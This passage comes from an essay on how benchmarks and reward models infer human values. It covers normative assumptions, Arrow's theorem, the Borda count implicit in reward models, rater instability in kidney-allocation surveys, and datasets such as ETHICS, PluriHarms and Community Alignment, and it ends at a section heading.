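Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. It concerns what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't establish it. People make such assumptions about each other constantly and often agree, which is why the reading in which Nina is kind seems obvious. Researchers often assume that people usually choose what is better for them, with some random error. That assumption would rule out the failed tormentor, but it would also lead to wrong conclusions about anyone who makes the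 same mistake repeatedly.

Looking inside a person's decision process might help to infer their values. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. The steps of her calculation would show which, but only to someone who already knew what each step referred to. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead suggests learning how people's actions relate to their rewards from cases in which the rewards are known. Someone still has to know the rewards in those cases, and the method works only if people act on what they want in much the same way elsewhere.

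Even if we assume that a person is perfectly rational, their behaviour is consistent with several possible rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a well-known family of them. We can assign each situation an arbitrary value, add it to the reward when the person arrives and subtract it when they leave, with the usual discount for delay. Along any course of action, these changes cancel except for the value subtracted on leaving the starting point, which is the same for every course, so the best course stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If an observer assumes only that the learner's choices become nearly as good as the best available over time, the observer can identify the learner's favourite action in each situation but not their ranking of the other actions.

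The answers that a benchmark infers from behaviour therefore depend on a normative assumption. Suppose a man says every morning that he will exercise, but watches television every evening. A designer who assumes that people do what they most want will conclude that he values television more, while one who allows for weakness of will may conclude that he values exercise more. A learning algorithm will score well if it is built on the same assumption as the benchmark, but observing more of the man's evenings would not show which assumption is right.

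Asking raters directly doesn't avoid this, because choosing reply A over reply B is also behaviour. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the usual training method assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the truth when raters disagree. Benchmark designers can at least state their assumptions and check whether the ranking of systems changes under other reasonable assumptions.

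Even with those assumptions settled, one person may want incompatible things. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an online essay, gives the example of someone who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. Its method weights each desire by how strongly the person holds it and how far their other values endorse it, then adds up the results. The method admittedly relies on arbitrary choices. For example, the person's view of liposuction may depend on whether they first hear it described as lazy people cheating or as efficient people optimising. The method would estimate the views they might form without undue influence, but the essay leaves open exactly what counts as undue influence.

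### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Combining the values of several people raises a similar problem. Add a third option to the wedding-dress example, so that you can (A) be gently honest, (B) praise the dress or (C) change the subject. Three groups of equal size rank the options as follows:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

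A majority's preferences can form a cycle even when each person is consistent. For example, two thirds of a group may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Whichever option the answer key then marks as best, two thirds of the group prefer one particular alternative. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model can reproduce such a cycle, whether it comes from a majority or from one person's choices.

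The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1950. Consider any rule that takes the rankings of two or more people over at least three options and produces a group ranking. One might want it to meet these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking covers all the options and never runs in a circle.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the group ranking.
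- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how people order those two, and not on what they think of a third option.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five. Majority voting on each pair fails the second condition, as the three groups show.

Arrow's theorem doesn't make every benchmark arbitrary. With only two options, majority voting meets all the conditions, so the problem arises when a designer combines several comparisons into one ranking. Majority cycles also disappear if the options lie along a single scale, such as reply length, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so it might not apply to a rule that also measured how strongly people feel. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*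 (2026) cautions that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, which fit numerical scores to probabilities. It still concludes that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral between values, which is a looser claim than Arrow's.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that training a reward model on many people's comparisons implicitly applies a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule ranks options by their average chance of being chosen over another option.

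This follows from how training fits the Bradley-Terry formula. At the best fit, each option's total predicted wins across all opponents equal its actual wins. Raising an option's score raises its predicted wins against every opponent, so the option with more actual wins gets the higher score, whichever opponents it beat. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give any option any score.

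Now suppose that 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. The table shows how often each option wins:

| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A wins a majority vote against either rival, but B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. Fitting the formula to these figures gives B a score about 0.3 higher than A's. The model then predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A.

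A benchmark that tested this model on the three pairs using majority labels would mark it wrong on A against B and score it two out of three. If the labels followed the Borda count, the same model would score three out of three. A model that ranked the options by majority vote would get the opposite scores. The score therefore depends on which rule the labels follow, even though each model has learned its own rule correctly. Both rules are defensible, since most people prefer A to B, but 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

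B's victory also depends on C. Without C, A wins by 60% to 40%, so the Borda count breaks Arrow's fourth condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this kind of rule can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A the winner. They would need to know roughly how others were voting, but a group trying to influence a chatbot might well know that.

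Changing how often each option appears can have a similar effect. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem persists with unlimited data. In the 60–40 case, if A and B appear equally often, B comes first only when C makes up more than a fifth of the options drawn for comparison. Shirali and colleagues also used a survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated how much each political group valued the four possible answers, then calculated the Borda counts. Changing how often each answer appeared by a total variation distance of 0.2 changed the winner.

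### What pooled comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model favours the option with the highest average value to people if unrecorded influences, such as who the rater is, vary the value of every option independently and in the same way. In general, however, comparisons don't contain enough information to identify that option. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest. Half of them choose B, and its average value is 1. If B were instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, half would still choose it, but its average value would be −1. No algorithm could distinguish these two populations using only their choices.

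This example assumes that raters always choose what they value more. If people choose less consistently when they care less, their choices provide some information about the strength of their preferences, but still not enough. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average value a voting rule could lose. They put each person's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumed that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry formula. The number β sets how reliably people choose what they value more. At β = 5, someone choosing between the top and bottom of their scale picks the top 99.3% of the time.

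Their measure, distortion, is the average value of the best option divided by the average value of what the rule selects, in the worst case. When each person answers one comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This bound is about 2.5 at β = 5. In the population used in the proof, a small minority cares a great deal about one option, while everyone else slightly prefers the others. The two groups are balanced so that every comparison splits evenly, so no rule can identify the minority's favorite. For the Borda count, Gölz and colleagues proved only that distortion stays below the square of that bound, about 6.4.

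A rule called maximal lotteries achieves the best possible guarantee. It picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative would beat the pick more often than lose to it. With the three equal groups, each option gets a one-in-three chance, and in the 60–40 case the rule always picks A.

These results also apply to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to visitors' votes, so the model at the top may be less useful to the average visitor than one below it. Gölz and colleagues add that the ranking can depend heavily on which pairs visitors see, and the site shows new and highly ranked models more often. They proved what could happen in the worst case, but didn't measure how inaccurate the actual leaderboard is. The theory also treats chatbot training as simpler than it is. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*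 (2026), a survey, notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce a vast range of replies and changes as developers collect more votes.

Asking different questions can recover some of the missing information. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves, for a standard model of choice, that comparisons of two options can't show whether people who value one option highly also tend to value another. It proposes asking people to choose the best of three instead. Suppose half of a population ranks A over B over C, and the other half has the reverse order. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody's first choice is B. In a second population, half rank B over A over C, and the other half have the reverse order. Every pair still splits evenly, but nobody's first choice is A. Asking people to choose the best of the three would therefore distinguish the two populations.

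Knowing which answers came from the same person also helps. Shirali and colleagues found that a second comparison from each rater lets a training method correct part of its error. If every type of rater answers on every pair, a method that trains the chatbot directly, without a reward model, can eventually learn the policy with the highest average value. But they proved that to do so it must use only the pairs on which all the types agree, which wastes much of the data. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids this waste but takes more resources.

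Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out what different kinds of question can reveal about a split in raters' answers. Suppose a large group splits 70–30 between gentle honesty and praise. Each person might choose honesty 70% of the time. Or 70% might always choose honesty and 30% always choose praise. Or 40% might always choose honesty while the other 60% have no preference and pick at random. If each person answers once, anonymously, all three groups produce the same data, and two people chosen at random have a 42% chance of disagreeing.

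Asking people the same question twice distinguishes these groups. On average, people contradict themselves 42% of the time in the first group, never in the second and 30% of the time in the third. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the rate at which people contradict themselves and the rate at which different people disagree measures how much of the split comes from lasting differences between people. Repetition still can't distinguish someone with no preference from someone who wavers evenly between two real ones, which requires letting raters decline to choose. The proof assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on their first, so raters who remember and repeat their first answer will seem more settled than they are.

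## Repeat surveys: how often one person changes their answer

Most surveys of moral judgment put each question to a person once, so they can't show whether that person would answer the same way next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, they asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney.

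### The kidney surveys

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies. Each session of the second, larger study contained 60 pairs of patients. The descriptions gave the years of life each patient would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

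Three of the six were easy, and nearly everyone chose the same patient in each. The other three were hard. In one, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but had no dependents, had waited three years and was obese.

Response stability is the share of times a person gives their own most frequent answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Someone who chooses Patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. With two options, stability cannot fall below 50%.

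| Item | Share of answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Hard 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Hard 2 (described above) | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Hard 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

On the hard items, some people always gave the same answer and others split theirs evenly. All but five of the 52 people analysed changed their answer on at least one of the six. Accidental clicks probably explain few of these changes, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The first study used simpler descriptions and had 19 people in its analysis. Their stability was about 99% on the easy items and 90–95% on the items intended to be hard, though only one of these hard items divided people as much as the researchers had planned.

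Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, ran a larger survey for *Moral Change or Noise?*, with up to five sessions about two days apart on average. Each patient in the survey had eight features, including drinking habits and past violent crimes. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the item. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

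Many people dropped out of these surveys. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 and then 82 people, but based their results on the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions. Of the 1,410 people in the later survey, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five. Those who stayed were probably more careful than those who left, and some may have remembered their earlier answers, so these figures may overstate how stable ordinary raters are. The measure also overstates stability when people see an item only a few times. Someone who answered by tossing a fair coin six times would, on average, appear 66% stable, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

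### The highest score a predictor can reach

Suppose a rater chooses Patient A 86% of the time, and a benchmark records one of her answers as correct. A system that has learned her usual answer will predict A every time and score 86%. It can't do better unless it can predict when she will choose B. This limit is called the noise ceiling, the highest score any predictor can reach given that human answers vary.

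The rater agrees with herself less often than that. Two of her answers match if both are A or both are B, which happens with probability

0.86² + 0.14² = 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76.

A system can therefore match her recorded answer 86% of the time, when she would match it only 76% of the time. The system scores higher because it always gives her usual answer and she sometimes doesn't, not because it understands her values better than she does.

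The calculation assumes that each answer is independent of the last and that everyone is equally stable. If half the raters never changed their answers and the other half were 72% stable, the average and the ceiling would both still be 86%. But two answers from the same person would now agree about 80% of the time. The spread between people in the second kidney study was about this large.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, then asked them again about a week later. On average, 14% of answers moved from one side of the scale to the other (8% to 20% across the dilemmas), and another 11% moved onto or off the neutral midpoint, which a two-option question doesn't have. The 14% isn't directly comparable to the 14% instability on the hard kidney items, because it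 compares two answers with each other, while the kidney figure compares each answer with the person's usual one. If people's answers vary at random, a 14% reversal rate corresponds to a response stability of about 92%.

A designer can raise the ceiling by asking each question more than once. If a rater gives her usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time. The ceiling also depends on the mix of items. Average stability across all six repeated items in the second kidney study was 93%, so a system that scored 93% against single answers would have almost no room to improve. But a system could get every easy item right and still fall well short of the ceiling on the hard ones, so a benchmark should report scores for easy and hard items separately.

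### Close calls and shifting rules

People change their answers most when the choice is close. Both kidney teams used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then added up the weighted features to score each patient. Answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer. The formula predicts this, since the probability that a person chooses the higher-scoring patient rises with the gap between the scores, reaching 86% at a gap of about 1.8. A person can therefore change their answer without changing their values.

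Keswani and colleagues also found that answers were less stable among people who considered more features and among people who took longer to decide. On the hard item described above, Boerstler and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the rest. These findings are evidence against haste as the main cause of changed answers, though neither team experimentally varied decision time or difficulty.

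The six repeated items show whether answers change, but not whether a person has started using a different rule. To study changes in the rule, both teams trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions on new pairs of patients. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for models of different people.

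The 79.6% figure understates people's consistency, because 60 answers aren't enough to recover a rule exactly. The researchers checked this with an artificial participant that followed a fixed list of criteria, giving the kidney to whoever had waited longer, then breaking ties by dependents, and so on. Models of this participant agreed with each other only 88.6% of the time. About 11 of the 20 points of disagreement between models of a real person could therefore arise without any inconsistency. The other nine may partly reflect changes in people's rules, but occasional random answers would also make the models differ, and a human rule may be harder to recover than a fixed list.

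Keswani and colleagues corrected for agreement that would occur by chance. Their measure of model stability is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. This decline is better evidence that people's rules really shifted, because random answers should be as common after two days as after eight. But the correlation is weak, and growing fatigue could also produce it.

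Instability also makes people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on each measure and compared the 153 people in the less stable half on both with the 147 in the more stable half on both. When each person's model was trained only on their own answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. With a small language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, but that model made more errors for every group than the individual models did. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, because unstable people have a lower noise ceiling. For the unstable group, errors also rose with time since training in three of four tests, as one would expect if some of these people's rules were changing.

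### Noise or a change of mind

Response stability ignores the order of a person's answers. Suppose one rater chooses Patient A in five sessions and then Patient B in the next five, while another alternates between them. Both are 50% stable, but the first seems to have changed her mind and the second seems undecided. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by checking whether a change lasts. They can also compare how often answers change within a single session, when a person has had little time to reconsider, and how often they change over several days.

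Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third round to look for lasting changes. People who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of changing it in the third as people who hadn't. If most of the first reversals had come from careful thought, we would expect them to last. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change their answers. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking or talking about it, but these people accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds.

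Most of the changes therefore don't seem to have come from reasoning. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people are often poor judges of why they changed an answer. The study also gave them no new arguments to consider, and we would expect few reasoned changes in a week without new information.

A lasting change isn't necessarily one that a benchmark should respect. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered a set of moral dilemmas, discussed them a week later with a chatbot programmed to favour a moral outlook, and answered them again two weeks after that. This design can show whether the chatbot's influence lasts, but not whether the chatbot gave people good reasons or just wore down their resistance.

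We also know little about changes over longer periods or on other moral questions. The kidney surveys lasted two weeks at most and asked lay people with nothing at stake. Answers to other moral questions may be similarly unstable, since Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality. The nearest comparison over a longer interval comes from finance. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examines 3,712 US households in which the same person reported in both 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they would take. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, compared with 0.66 after a week in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study. The questions are too different for a strict comparison, and the 2008 financial crisis gave people good reason to reconsider.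 The average answer barely changed, so a benchmark that checked only the average would have missed most of the change.

### Which answer to keep

If a rater's answers vary at random around a steady preference, the benchmark should keep her usual answer. If she changed her mind after more thought, it should keep the later answer, which is closer to a considered judgment. If she regards the patients as equally deserving, it should accept either answer, because a system shouldn't be penalised for failing to predict an arbitrary choice.

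The choices alone often can't show which case applies. Keswani and colleagues found that the more stable participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better, or getting tired and ignoring information they would normally consider, which would make their earlier answers better. The researchers recommend asking people to explain their choices, and suggest showing some of them where their answers conflict. A rater who sees her two answers side by side can say which she stands by, although she may make up a reason on the spot. If the cause remains unclear, a benchmark can keep all her answers with their dates and score a system against how often she chose each option.

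Removing every unstable item would raise the noise ceiling, but it would also remove the most informative questions. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls reveal the most about how someone weighs one consideration against another. Easy items reveal much less, because many different sets of weights would lead a person to choose the same patient.

### Language models and the option to toss a coin

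A test that uses only easy items can miss disagreements between models and people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models kidney choices from earlier human studies, including Boerstler and colleagues' repeated items. The models nearly always matched people on the easy items, but on several of the hard ones, most models favoured the patient most people had rejected. For example, they gave more weight than people did to working hours after the transplant and less to time on the waiting list.

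The models also varied less than the human group. On a separate set of 14 pairs, 17% of human answers went against the majority, while the figure for each model over 60 runs was between 0.2% and 6%. But the human figure combines disagreement between people with changes by individuals, whereas each model's figure comes from asking one system repeatedly. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison, arguing that many users may consult the same model, so its answers should reflect the range of human opinion. We would still need one person's repeated answers to find out whether a model is more consistent than a person.

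The models were also consistent partly because they saw each pair in the same form every time. When the researchers swapped the two patients' positions, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 36% of the pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro changed none. The kidney surveys shuffled the patients' positions for human participants, so a model tested without shuffling can look more stable than it is. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

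An experiment reported in *Indecision Modeling* (2020) shows how much hesitation a forced choice can hide. In it, 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 pairs, while another 62 could choose to toss a coin instead:

| Group | Majority's patient | Other patient | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Allowed to toss a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

The second group chose the coin 30% of the time. If undecided people picked at random when forced to choose, those 275 answers would split equally between the patients, and the less popular patient would get 23% of the total. In the group that had to choose, that patient got only 17%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have preferred a coin toss chose the less popular patient about 29% of the time when they had to decide, so they were leaning towards one patient but weren't willing to commit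 to the choice. In *Who gets the kidney?*, the university's news article on the study, Fetzer (2026) quotes Hosseini on one possible reason, which is that people may not want to be responsible for the decision.

When Dickerson and colleagues offered the models a coin toss, most of them almost never took it. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference for most of them. The researchers then trained four smaller models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on another ten from each. When the people had to choose a patient, the best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%. A simple decision tree reached 78%, which suggests that variation in the human answers was limiting both methods. But the people didn't answer the same pairs again, so we can't calculate the noise ceiling to check this.

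Training also taught the models to choose the coin, but in more than 60% of the cases where they did, the person had chosen a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had chosen the coin. A benchmark that compared only the overall rate of coin tosses could therefore give a good score to a model that hadn't learned which choices people find hard.

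## Datasets with many raters: what a single answer leaves out

In the kidney surveys, a few people answered the same questions many times. Most value benchmarks instead have many people answer each question once, and their designers then decide how much of the disagreement to keep. Some designers drop every item the raters disagree on, so each remaining item has one answer. Others keep all the ratings and score a system on how well it predicts them.

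### Keeping only the items people agree on

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, character, well-being and everyday morality. In one example, a man sees someone running for a lift and presses the button that closes the door. Paid workers wrote most of the scenarios, and other workers relabelled them. For justice, duty and everyday morality, the benchmark kept an item only if at least four of five labellers agreed on it. For character traits, all three labellers had to agree.

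The researchers also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They took longer stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They kept only stories with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

There is a good case for using questions on which nearly everyone agrees. A system that answers one of them differently has probably made a mistake rather than sided with a minority. The majority label and the split of answers are also nearly the same, so the designer doesn't have to choose between them, and the noise ceiling is close to 100%.

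But agreement among five people is weak evidence of agreement in general. If a population splits 70–30 on an item, at least four of five raters drawn at random will agree about 56% of the time. Even if the population is evenly split, they will agree that often 38% of the time. ETHICS probably contains fewer disputed items than these figures suggest, because its designers asked for clear-cut cases.

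The results of filtering for agreement also depend on who the raters are. The ETHICS raters were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. As a check, ten workers in India relabelled each short item in the everyday-morality test, and their majority matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar idioms and misreadings caused many of the mismatches. However, these items had already passed a filter for agreement among Western raters, so the check can't show how the two groups would have differed on the discarded items, or on questions that Indian writers might have raised.

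A filtered test also can't show whether a system can detect controversial questions. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 Reddit stories on which each side received 40–60% of the votes. A model that can detect controversy should be less certain about these stories than about clear cases. In random pairs of one contentious and one clear story, the best model was less certain about the contentious one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same model had labelled 90% of the ordinary everyday-morality items correctly. Current models are far stronger, but we still couldn't infer from a high score on clear cases how they handle contentious ones.

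Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, filtered for agreement on a much less settled question, which is whether one proposal for AI safety research is better than another. They argue that when people often disagree about what is correct, a benchmark should focus on the cases where they agree. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a language model, on a scale from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair:

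| Preferences counted | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 53% | 370 |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49% | 353 |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% | 76 |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 65 |

Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, and strong confidence before discussion went with only slightly higher agreement. Agreement was clearly above the 50% expected by chance only when researchers were strongly confident after discussion, although with 65 comparisons some of the increase could be luck. Baig and colleagues therefore kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to at most ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that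 other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

Each label is one researcher's opinion, and other researchers reject about one in four. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. When a model's answer differs from a label, the answer may be wrong, or it may match the view of researchers who disagreed with the label.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found the text confusing. In 23%, they had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work. In 21%, they gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and feasibility. Filtering for agreement removes misreadings, which discussion can correct, but it also removes cases where two researchers weigh novelty differently because they may value different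 things.

### Choosing requests that divide people

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for items on which people would disagree. They started with 5,692 requests from an existing safety test and had a language model write eleven versions of each, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. Other models tagged the resulting 62,612 requests with the harmful actions, effects and values they involved.

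A genetic algorithm then selected 150 requests. It started with many candidate sets and repeatedly combined and altered those closest to a target mix, which put 64% of the requests in the middle three of the eleven harm levels and spread the other features evenly. The selection could include at most two versions of the same original request.

One hundred people in the United States rated all 150 requests from 0 (harmless) to 100. Their ratings correlated at 0.59 with the model's target harm levels, and raters disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range. One such request asked which objects academic studies most often document in cases of self-harm. A student or a person in crisis could send that request, and raters may have pictured different senders.

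Features of the request explained 27% of the variation in ratings. People gave higher ratings to requests involving direct dangers, such as harm to children, self-harm and crime. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had encountered more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Li and colleagues point out that traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation was between requests. Still, a rater's age, politics and education would be a poor substitute for that person's ratings of other requests.

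The tests of personalisation support this. Li and colleagues gave language models information about 100 of the requests and had them predict each person's ratings of the other 50. For GPT-4.1, the average errors were:

| What the model received | Average error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 26.3 |
| The group's average ratings | 25.4 |
| A written summary of the person's values | 23.3 |
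| The person's own ratings | 19.6 |

Using the person's own ratings cut the error by almost a quarter compared with using the group's averages. Some of this gain may have come from learning whether the person tends to give high or low numbers, rather than what they consider harmful. The remaining error of almost 20 points is large, given that the model had seen 100 of the person's ratings. But nobody rated the same request twice, so we can't tell how much of the error a better model could remove. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people rated near-equivalent requests inconsistently, which suggests that some of it is unavoidable.

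### Models and people on real dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of Reddit forum as ETHICS but kept the disagreement among readers. Its dataset has 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, with readers' verdicts and reasons. One poster asked whether it was acceptable not to pay for a brother's graduate school.

Language models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text, so a model might have memorized the verdicts. To reduce this risk, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post, then asked it three times whether the result still resembled the forum. Only 7.2% of the posts passed all three checks. The Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, about 32 for each dilemma.

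The researchers asked each model about a dilemma once for each human judgment of it. They then took the difference between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable. With only two possible answers, this equals the total variation distance described earlier.

The average difference was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Pooling answers from several models reduced it to 0.22. The models' answers were close to people's when at least 90% of the human judgments agreed, but when people were almost evenly divided, the difference rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the pooled answers.

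This pattern depends partly on how decisively models answer. Suppose 55% of people find something acceptable. A model that calls it acceptable every time is off by 0.45, while one that answers at random is off by only 0.05. If 95% of people find it acceptable, the errors are reversed. A model that always gives the majority answer will look worse as people become more divided. Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often settled on a single answer in the divided cases. That is a serious fault in a system meant to forecast opinion, but less serious in an adviser whose reply acknowledges the disagreement.

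The explanations are evidence that the models also drew on a narrower range of values than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 categories. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

They then tried to widen the range of the models' answers. For each topic, they estimated how often people appealed to each value. Before each answer, they drew a few values according to those frequencies and told the model to judge the dilemma by those values. The average difference fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 where people were most divided. On 300 new dilemmas from the same forum, it fell from 0.24 to 0.11.

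The low overall average suggests that the method did more than add randomness, because more random answers would have helped where people were divided but done harm where they agreed. However, when 100 people compared single replies, they preferred a version that combined several sets of values only 51.6% of the time, though they rated it as covering more perspectives.

### Candidate answers that are too alike

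Even with thousands of raters, a dataset can reveal only the preferences its answer choices allow people to express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some users would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, the raters' choices can't reveal this difference.

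To find out how often this happens, they surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday requests. The researchers had picked three of the replies to differ in values, and the fourth was a language model's default. The analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression"). For a request about redecorating a living room, one reply stressed durability and another personal style.

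People's choices ranged widely over both scales in every country. The researchers also had 21 language models reply to the same requests and used another model to place the replies on the scales. In English, all 21 leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of the participants' scores were at or above the models' lowest scores on both scales.

That 41% probably exaggerates the mismatch, because it compares scores with different amounts of chance variation. If the two scales had equal numbers of requests, each person's position on a scale came from only about seven choices, while each model's position came from all the requests. Even people who chose at random would have spread out over both scales. But a simpler count supports the main conclusion. For a typical model, 60–80% of the sets of four replies contained no traditional reply, and a similar share contained no survival-oriented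 one.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then tested whether this matters for learning. They took requests from PRISM, an existing dataset of people's choices between chatbot replies, and used a language model to simulate raters who always preferred one kind of value. They trained models on the resulting choices and measured how often the trained model's reply expressed that value more strongly than the original model's. A result of 50% would mean the training had no effect.

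For traditional values, one common training method reached 50% when the candidates came from a single model and 53% when they came from 21 models. It reached 82% when one model wrote all four candidates together and was told to make them represent diverse values. Most other combinations of value and training method improved similarly, though just showing a small model examples of survival-oriented choices still didn't work. Adding more models helped much less than asking one model for variety, because the 21 models tended to write similar replies.

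The team used this technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of about 192,000 comparisons. The raters were 3,196 paid workers in the same five countries as the survey, separate from its 15,000 participants. More than 2,500 of the comparisons have answers from at least ten people, and the workers explained their choices in 28% of the conversations. These explanations are useful because someone who picks the durable sofa may care about security or just prefer the shorter reply.

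### Predicting individual raters and new questions

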